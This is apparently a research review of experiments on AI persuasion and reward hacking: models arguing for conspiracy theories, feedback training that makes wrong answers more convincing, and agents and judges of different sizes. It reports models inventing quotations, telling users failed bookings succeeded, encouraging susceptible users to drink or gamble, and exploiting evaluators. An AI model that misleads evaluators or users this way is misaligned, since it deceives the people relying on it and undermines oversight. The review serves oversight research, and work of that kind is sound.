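The largest body of evidence on true and false persuasion concerns conspiracy theories. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, GPT-5.2 argued against a theory that each participant believed. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 0-to-100 scale. It fell by 1.4 points in a comparison group that chatted with the model about something else. Of those who began above the midpoint, 23 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent in the comparison group. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about four fifths of the effect of a conversation.

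*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the reverse. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief could move in either direction. Fact-checking with an AI search tool rated 91 per cent of the theories as false, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

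| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When the models were free to lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive on average, but it produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Yet people in that experiment rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the arguments against). One reason may be that they had picked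 theories they already found partly credible. An agent rewarded for such ratings would have earned more by misleading people.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It reports that in an experiment with news headlines, misleading explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, for both true and false headlines.

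Requiring GPT-4o to use accurate information gave the true side a clear advantage. The model's effect fell by more than half when it argued for the theories but barely changed when it argued against them. This was partly because the model ignored its instructions in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to argue for a theory, and often argued against it instead. But it was also less persuasive when it followed them. This resembles the economists' distinction between senders who can fake evidence and senders who can only select it. The model could still raise belief through selection, by presenting true but suggestive facts without their context.

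GPT-5.2 behaved much like the constrained GPT-4o without being given the same instruction. When asked to promote the theories, it complied in only 21 per cent of conversations and mostly argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points. In these experiments, the advantage of true claims seems to have depended more on what the model was willing to say than on listeners' ability to detect falsehoods.

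Two further results are more encouraging. After the model had promoted a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. When participants drafted a social media post, the share willing to publish one supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most about 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear sharing something false will damage their reputation. If so, evaluators who have to put their name to a verdict may be harder to mislead than these changes in private belief imply.

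### Truth's advantage against a better persuader

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compares a stronger persuader with a weaker one on the same questions. All the listeners in the table below initially disagreed with their adviser, with about 90 per cent confidence on average.

| Adviser | Success when arguing for the right answer | Success when arguing for the wrong answer | Truth's advantage |
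|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

The experimenters made each adviser right half the time, so replacing the human adviser with GPT-5 raises approval by 21.5 points. Better recognition of right answers contributes 6.5 points and greater acceptance of wrong ones contributes 15, so the persuasion share is 70 per cent. The same calculation for the quiz gives 75 per cent, because Claude gained 3.5 points over human persuaders on right answers and 10.3 on wrong ones. Both designs fixed the adviser's accuracy, so the agent could not gain approval by being right more often. In practice, a more capable agent would usually be right more often, which would lower the share.

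These figures are not a reliable measure of the effect of skill. Truth's advantage with GPT-5 was not statistically significantly different from its advantage with people. In the quiz, people already accepted 85 per cent of the right answers that human persuaders argued for, which left more skilled persuaders little room to improve. Adjusted for what quiz takers already knew, truth's advantage was slightly larger with Claude than with human persuaders in percentage points (19 against 15), but smaller as a ratio (1.9 against 2.4).

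People may also argue badly for things they don't believe. When human advisers defended their own original answer, they succeeded 56 per cent of the time if it was right and 43 per cent if it was wrong, a gap of 13 points that is close to GPT-5's. When they had to argue against that answer, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26 per cent if it was wrong. So truth's larger advantage with human advisers may arise because they struggle to defend what they think is false, not because they lack skill. Experiments that put stronger and weaker AI advocates before the same judge avoid this problem.

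The conspiracy experiments show no clear trend across models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved belief further than GPT-4o did in both directions, although the participants came from separate samples. The three newer models were about equally persuasive overall, but truth had a 9-point advantage with Gemini, a 2-point disadvantage with Grok and a 6-point disadvantage with Claude.

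## Whether feedback training makes people accept more wrong answers

In the experiments on quizzes and conspiracy theories, the researchers told each model which side to argue. Feedback training gives no such instruction, so a model might get more answers right, defend its wrong answers better, or both. To test which happens, Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained models for approval and had people judge answers from before and after training. Their study is the most direct evidence on the question, but other researchers dispute how far it applies to ordinary training.

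### Two tasks and three rewards

Both models had about 7 billion parameters. One, a version of Llama 2, answered questions about passages several thousand words long. For each question, it had to choose between the right answer and the wrong answer that human readers had chosen most often, then argue for its choice. The other, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

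Wen and colleagues first trained the models to imitate example answers, then ran reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about such questions, and another on 38,716 preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

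They chose that rule to imitate their evaluators, who in a pilot had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). The correlation between true correctness and the verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who did poorly or carelessly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version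 of a model had written an answer, and an answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50 per cent confident in it.

### More approval without more accuracy

Approval rose in all three settings, while accuracy barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance | Extra wrong answers approved, per 100 | Extra right answers approved, per 100 |
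|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 10.8 | −4.8 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 14.4 | −0.1 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the approval and error figures if accuracy stayed exactly the same. When evaluators approve one more wrong answer, approvals and errors both rise by one. When they approve one more right answer, approvals rise by one and errors fall by one. So the increase in wrong answers approved is half the sum of the changes in approvals and errors. In the first row, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, which gives an increase of 10.8 points.

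By this measure, persuasion accounts for about 89 per cent of the approval gained with the general reward model and all of it in programming. With the task-specific reward model, it accounts for more than the whole gain, because evaluators also approved fewer right answers. These shares are sensitive to small changes in accuracy. If accuracy fell by two points in the run with the general reward model, wrong answers would account for all of that gain too.

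The false acceptance figures come only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, roughly 100 in each setting, so each increase has a margin of error of more than 10 points either way. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so both versions defended the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. On the programming problems, the two versions' wrong programs could differ in how wrong they were, so some of the rise in false acceptance may reflect programs that were closer to correct.

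These restricted figures don't quite fit the approval formula. Using them anyway, with about half of the reading answers and two thirds of the programs wrong, gives a persuasion payoff of about 12 points in each setting, which is broadly in line with the table.

Less careful checking doesn't seem to explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was also widespread. Depending on the setting, 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model's output. Readers also became more likely to approve a wrong answer with complete confidence.

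### How the wrong answers became convincing

Wen and colleagues could see what had misled the evaluators because the evaluators explained their verdicts. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within an answer, and the evidence it invented often had little to do with its answer. After training, it stuck to one option and invented more relevant evidence. In an answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations containing precise economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other answers, it quoted the passage selectively or hid a faulty causal step in an otherwise orderly argument.

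After feedback training, the programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with more tangled branching and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. It made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent.

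Some of these changes are ordinary improvements in writing. An argument that supports its own conclusion is better written whether or not the conclusion is true. Larger models have less to gain from this kind of improvement because they already write coherently. Invented quotations are different because their only use is to mislead.

Developers may find such behaviour hard to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

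They also trained the models with a reward for being correct, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions again. The models' accuracy rose, and false acceptance rose far less than it had under the approval-based rewards. The larger rise therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But people's approval rose only slightly or fell. People often answered that they were unsure, because the reward for being correct had done nothing to improve the models' arguments.

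That is roughly what the formula predicts for evaluators who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Judging by the error rates, readers approved about 65 per cent of right answers and 47 per cent of wrong ones before training with the general reward model. The difference between those rates, called discrimination, is only 0.18, so a model that became 10 points more accurate would gain less than 2 points of approval.

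### Missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. Even before feedback training, the model chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

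They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage's length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and 86 to 88 per cent did not. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

So the agent usually couldn't find out which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't check. That left better arguments as the main way to score higher. Some improvement in accuracy may still have been possible with the shortened passages, since accuracy did rise when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, presumably with the same passages.

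Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both the agent and the reward model the whole passage, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also had the agent reason before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model instructions for telling verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

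To separate these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but took the full passages away again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the passage. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and this no longer happened. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile, since a newer model or a better prompt was enough to remove it. Their definition is narrow. It excludes a run in which reward rises and accuracy stays flat, even though all of the gain in reward would come from something other than correctness.

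They also reran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the answers, so they measured accuracy but not human false acceptance. An agent can become both more accurate and more misleading. Suppose the repaired agent's remaining wrong answers had become as convincing to people as those in the original study, so that false acceptance rose from 47 to 70 per cent. With a discrimination of 0.18, the 23-point gain in accuracy would add about 4 points to approval, and persuasion would add between 6 and 7. Nobody has measured whether this happened, but there is some reason to expect that it did not, because the reward model can check quotations against the passage.

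The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun the training for this task, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Whether the restrictions were realistic

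Chandna and colleagues had posted an earlier version of their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, along with a reply from the original team. The team defends the restrictions as part of the design. It says it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real evaluators who have too little time to check every argument against a long article. It adds that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that although leading companies may be able to afford long ones, many others can't. The team also points out that it never instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it.

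Part of the dispute is about what counts as unintended. Wen and colleagues first presented their training as standard practice, in contrast to earlier studies that deliberately induced misleading behaviour. In their reply, they instead call the experiment a "model organism", a system researchers build to exhibit a problem they want to study, and say that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues think a company would treat the missing passages as serious bugs.

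They also complain that the paper never mentions the missing passages. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. But the appendix also leaves the passage out of the agent's inputs, although the agent saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The reply is most persuasive about the evaluator, since people do approve work they haven't fully checked. Still, a reader with three minutes can skim part of a passage or search it for a quotation, and this reward model could do neither. The earlier debate experiments that the team cites as precedent also hid the passage from judges but gave them other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

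The reply is weaker when applied to the agent, because a shortage of human time doesn't justify withholding the full passage from the system that has to answer the question. Withholding it also makes the experiment a poor model of a widening capability gap, in which the agent knows more than its evaluator. In the original experiment, neither the agent nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right, and in the repaired one, both could read the whole passage. Neither team tested an agent that had the full passage with a reward model that lacked it.

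Together, the two experiments suggest that what the agent and the evaluator can see determines whether the agent gains more from honesty or persuasion. They can't show how the payoff from persuasion changes with capability, because neither team compared agents of different sizes under the same conditions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the skill of their evaluators.

### An agent that knows more than its evaluator

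*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot agent that advised customers in a simulated shop. Only the chatbot could see a table of every product's features. A typical customer needed a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three models, and then bought one or none.

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. Another language model played the customers and supplied the ratings. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. The chatbot learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. The researchers trained another version on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned whether the product met the requirement.

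They then tested both versions on 200 people. The score for real value was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
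| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, because they couldn't tell good advice from bad during the conversation. The misleading chatbot's immediate ratings were 0.05 points higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance, although its customers made much worse decisions. It had learned to please a simulated judge, but this brought no measurable extra approval from real people.

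The remedy fits a myopic agent because it changes what the evaluator knows rather than how far ahead the agent plans. Liang and colleagues use a language model to predict what would follow from the customer's decision instead of waiting for real outcomes, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The prediction may be wrong, but the conversation isn't an input to it, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

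An agent can also mislead people with statements that are literally true, which is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that feedback training made assistants more prone to statements that show no regard for the truth, notably paltering. Checking each claim separately would not catch paltering, so an evaluator would also need to know what the agent had left out.

### Explanations without training for approval

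Explanations might cause some of the rise in false acceptance even when a model hasn't learned to win approval with them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five kinds of explanation.

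| What people saw with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help, but their figures support a milder conclusion. One-sided arguments raised approval of wrong answers by 5 points and of right answers by 14, so about a quarter of the extra approval went to wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw both sides, though they approved more answers of both kinds. Each percentage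 is based on fewer than 100 verdicts, so differences of 5 points may be due to chance.

No one had trained these explanations to win the participants' approval, and they raised false acceptance much less than training did in the study by Wen and colleagues. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that training for approval raises false acceptance beyond the ordinary effect of an explanation. Arguments against the answer were the only addition that clearly pointed towards fewer wrong approvals, and the usual training procedure doesn't require an agent to supply them.

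The human preferences behind a reward model may be unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the choices people had just made between two texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate test on reward models, between a sixth and a third of the preference labels had to be wrong before the reward signal lost half its strength. Scores on the standard accuracy check hardly changed, so developers who relied on it would not have noticed the problem.

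Random errors mostly slow learning down. Unstable preferences would favour persuasion only if they leaned towards answers with a feature the agent could learn to produce, such as confidence. Wu's result makes this easier to imagine, since people who don't remember their own choices may be easy to influence, but it doesn't show that this happens.

### Feedback from users

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give during ordinary conversations, which are free and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training might teach a model. Carroll and the other critics of Wen and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong that incentive is when the feedback comes from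 paid annotators.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and it learned to encourage them.

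Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. The remaining users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

Training can reward manipulation when a model can tell which users will approve of it. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve of harmful encouragement and the other 98 reject it. Training would discourage a model from encouraging everyone, because it would gain 2 approvals and lose 98. If the model can tell the users apart, it can encourage only the 2 and keep the approval of the other 98. Average approval then rises by at most 2 percentage points, which a developer who watched only the average would see as a small improvement.

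In the main experiment, the model saw a description of each user that mentioned traits such as gullibility. The researchers also tried less obvious clues. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to exploit the gameable users even faster. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

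This ability to target people is the main reason to treat user feedback differently from feedback by paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can gain only from tricks that work on annotators in general, such as exploiting people's tendency to neglect base rates. A model that talks to a user, or has access to earlier conversations, can adapt to that person's weaknesses. The distinction is less clear when annotators talk with the model before rating it.

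An annotator who approves a wrong program has misjudged it, but a user who rewards a chatbot for supporting a bad decision may know that the decision is bad and simply enjoy the support. The term "false acceptance" therefore describes the failed bookings well but fits the therapy conversations only loosely.

The model did all of this without needing a long-term plan, in conversations of one or two turns. Training it on rewards over as many as ten turns did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour, apparently because training became unstable. A myopic agent can therefore learn to target susceptible people if it can recognise them within the episode.

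Safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task this stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

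All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible people if they exist, but not how many exist or how strongly real users would reward such treatment. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that the problem can also arise with real users.

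Williams and colleagues repeated their experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased after training in all three. They tuned the training less carefully for these models, so the results are weak evidence about whether a larger model gains more approval by manipulation than a smaller one.

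## Varying the strength of the agent and of an automated evaluator

Researchers can study how the payoff from persuasion depends on the capability gap by training agents of different strengths against one evaluator, or one agent against evaluators of different strengths. Using human evaluators would be slow and expensive, so nearly all such experiments use an automated evaluator and compare its reward with a better measure of quality. The results of two influential studies from 2022 seem to conflict on what happens when the agent becomes more capable.

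### Capable agents and a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine reward functions that each left out or misjudged part of what a designer would want. They then varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

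With five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain agent size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 60 miles per hour and must slow to 50 to let the agent's car join. The average speed of all 21 cars is 50 if it joins and 57 if it stops on the ramp permanently. Smaller agents learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car, which stranded its passengers.

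The researchers also varied other kinds of capability. When they gave a traffic agent finer control of its cars, or gave the COVID-19 agent more test results, the true reward fell but the agent's flawed reward stayed about the same.

The remaining four rewards caused no such problem. One Riverraid reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The diabetes result is also debatable. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues count this as worse because they define the true reward as the cost of treatment.

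A formula calculated the reward in these simulations, so they did not involve persuasion. They do show that a loophole may not increase an agent's reward until the agent is skilled enough to find it, and that an evaluator who has only watched weaker agents may get no warning.

### Larger reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the evaluator as well as the agent. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and defined the true score. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an agent's answers against a smaller model and tracked the true score.

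They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the agent writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other kind was ordinary reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the usual measure of how far the agent has drifted from its starting point, the gain in true score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

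where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the reward model's errors use up that improvement.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the true score peaks with a gain of 0.5 when the reward model picks from about 6 answers. With about 150 answers, the gain falls to zero, even though the reward model's own score is higher. With a better reward model, whose $\beta$ is 0.25, the true score would peak at about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. In the experiments, $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model got larger, so larger evaluators allowed more optimisation before the true score peaked. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

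The experiments covered only two sizes of agent, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger agent started with better answers and gained less true score from optimisation. Its true score peaked at about the same $d$, and the difference between its reward and its true score was almost the same as for the smaller agent, so it did not exploit the reward model more. The unearned share of its gain was probably higher, though, because the unearned amount was about the same and the real improvement was smaller.

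*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against extrapolating its curves to agents that can actively manipulate a reward model. The researchers thought their own models were too weak to do this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the earlier paper's reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In the 2024 study, lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as length, which is another reason to doubt that exploitation always increases with size.

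### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they covered different ranges of agent size. Pan and colleagues compared agents at least a hundredfold apart in size, while the two agents in the other study differed by a factor of five. A threshold could easily lie outside that narrower range.

The loopholes also differed in how much skill they took to find. Small networks never found the strategy of stopping the car. Gao and colleagues started with language models that could already write fluent answers, and models of both sizes could probably produce whatever their reward models overrated, such as excessive length.

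*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the results. It trained a 4-billion-parameter agent against seven deliberately degraded evaluators while an exact checker scored every output. Evaluator errors did no harm when they left the outputs ranked in the right order. In the traffic example, average speed probably ranks a smooth merge above a clumsy one, so it is a good enough reward for an agent that can only merge well or badly. It fails once the agent can also choose never to merge, because it ranks that option too high. Greater capability would then matter mainly when it gives the agent an option that the evaluator ranks wrongly.

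Sudden changes can happen with language models too. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports an environment in which only models above a certain size exploited their reward. Those models had also become measurably able to predict what the evaluator would accept.

### Crossing agents with judges

In most experiments, a weaker evaluator also means a wider gap, so it is hard to tell which matters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two by training two sizes of agent against several language-model judges. The agents solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the judge saw each solution but no answer key. The table shows the results over 150 training steps with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

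| Judge | Agent | Accuracy | Approval | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 45% to 99% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | 56% to 98% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 27% to 86% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | 36% to 78% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 16% to 47% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 22% to 54% |

Approval rose in every row without any rise in accuracy. The larger agent could have become more accurate, because its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang used the same training recipe but rewarded correct answers. Rewarding correct answers did not detectably help the smaller agent, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence about the judge.

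Tripling the agent's size changed the final false acceptance rate by at most 8 points, and in no consistent direction. Replacing the smallest judge with the largest cut the rate roughly in half. By these figures, the judge's quality mattered much more than the agent's size.

The false acceptance figures probably overstate how much more convincing the wrong answers became. They come from answers the agent sampled during training, and training made those samples less erratic. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the smaller agent's samples rose from 23 to as much as 47 per cent, although its single best answers to new problems were no more accurate. Training therefore removed some careless, easily caught errors, which raises false acceptance even if the remaining wrong answers are no more convincing. The accuracy and approval figures avoid this problem because they come from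 the agent's best answers to new problems.

The wrong answers that judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge approved it. Training had favoured fluent solutions that contained a slip, and there was no sign of cunning arguments.

To test whether the gap sets the speed of exploitation, Wang compared a 0.5-billion-parameter agent facing the 3-billion judge with a 1.5-billion agent facing the 7-billion judge. If the gap sets the speed, the first judge should resist exploitation for at least as long as the second, because it is 6.3 times the size of its agent and the second is only 4.9 times. Instead, half of the wrong answers that the first judge could still have rejected got through after 26 training steps, compared with 90 steps for the second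 judge. A second comparison also suggested that the gap does not set the speed.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that the gap is not the main influence. Wang tested only 12 combinations of agent and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the agent, and in the twelfth it was smaller but about equally good at the problems, so the gap could still matter when the agent is much more capable than the judge.

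Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The agent started slightly below that, peaked at about 73 per cent, and then became less accurate while its reward kept rising. This happened faster with an even weaker judge. Either the judge's weakness itself or the wider gap it creates could explain that result.

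### Larger agents in open-ended tasks

Mahmoud and colleagues measured something close to the persuasion share. Their agents answered medical questions, and a verifier gave credit for each checklist item it marked as satisfied. At intervals during training, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited items that all three reference models rejected. With a weak verifier, this wrongly credited share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, while the answers' real quality levelled off. It stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong verifier.

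When the experiment was repeated with the weak verifier and agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that each agent got wrongly started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. The share was no higher for the largest agent than for the smallest, which was less than a quarter of its size.

Results for creative writing are more mixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained agents of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories that a judge preferred, and used a separate 32-billion-parameter model to measure quality. When the judge gave its verdict immediately, larger agents reached higher quality. When it reasoned first, the largest agent reached the highest quality, but its quality began to decline after about 130 steps. The next largest peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of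 the run, at about 460. Larger agents may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say their data do not identify the cause.

In the same study, a larger judge generally led to better stories, even when the judge was already larger than the agent. But size alone does not make an evaluator hard to fool. Wang tested three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers, and after training they accepted 37, 67 and 85 per cent of the wrong answers that they would at first have rejected. *HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models and found that one with 20 billion parameters was easier to fool than several much smaller ones.

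Tests of finished coding agents suggest that more capable agents may exploit their evaluators less. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all the models passed the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests, so their visible scores were less inflated. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models. These results fit the idea that an agent able to do the work has less to gain from faking it. However, they may equally reflect newer training methods, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, declines to infer a general effect of scale from them.

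### Rating persuasion and detection separately

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a formula for how the gap affects an evaluator's chance of success. They treat evaluation as a contest between an agent trying to get away with something and an evaluator trying to stop it, and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess. If the agent's rating is $G$ points above the evaluator's, then

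$$P(\text{evaluator wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{G/400}}$$

An evaluator with the same rating as the agent wins 50 per cent of the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24 per cent, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 per cent.

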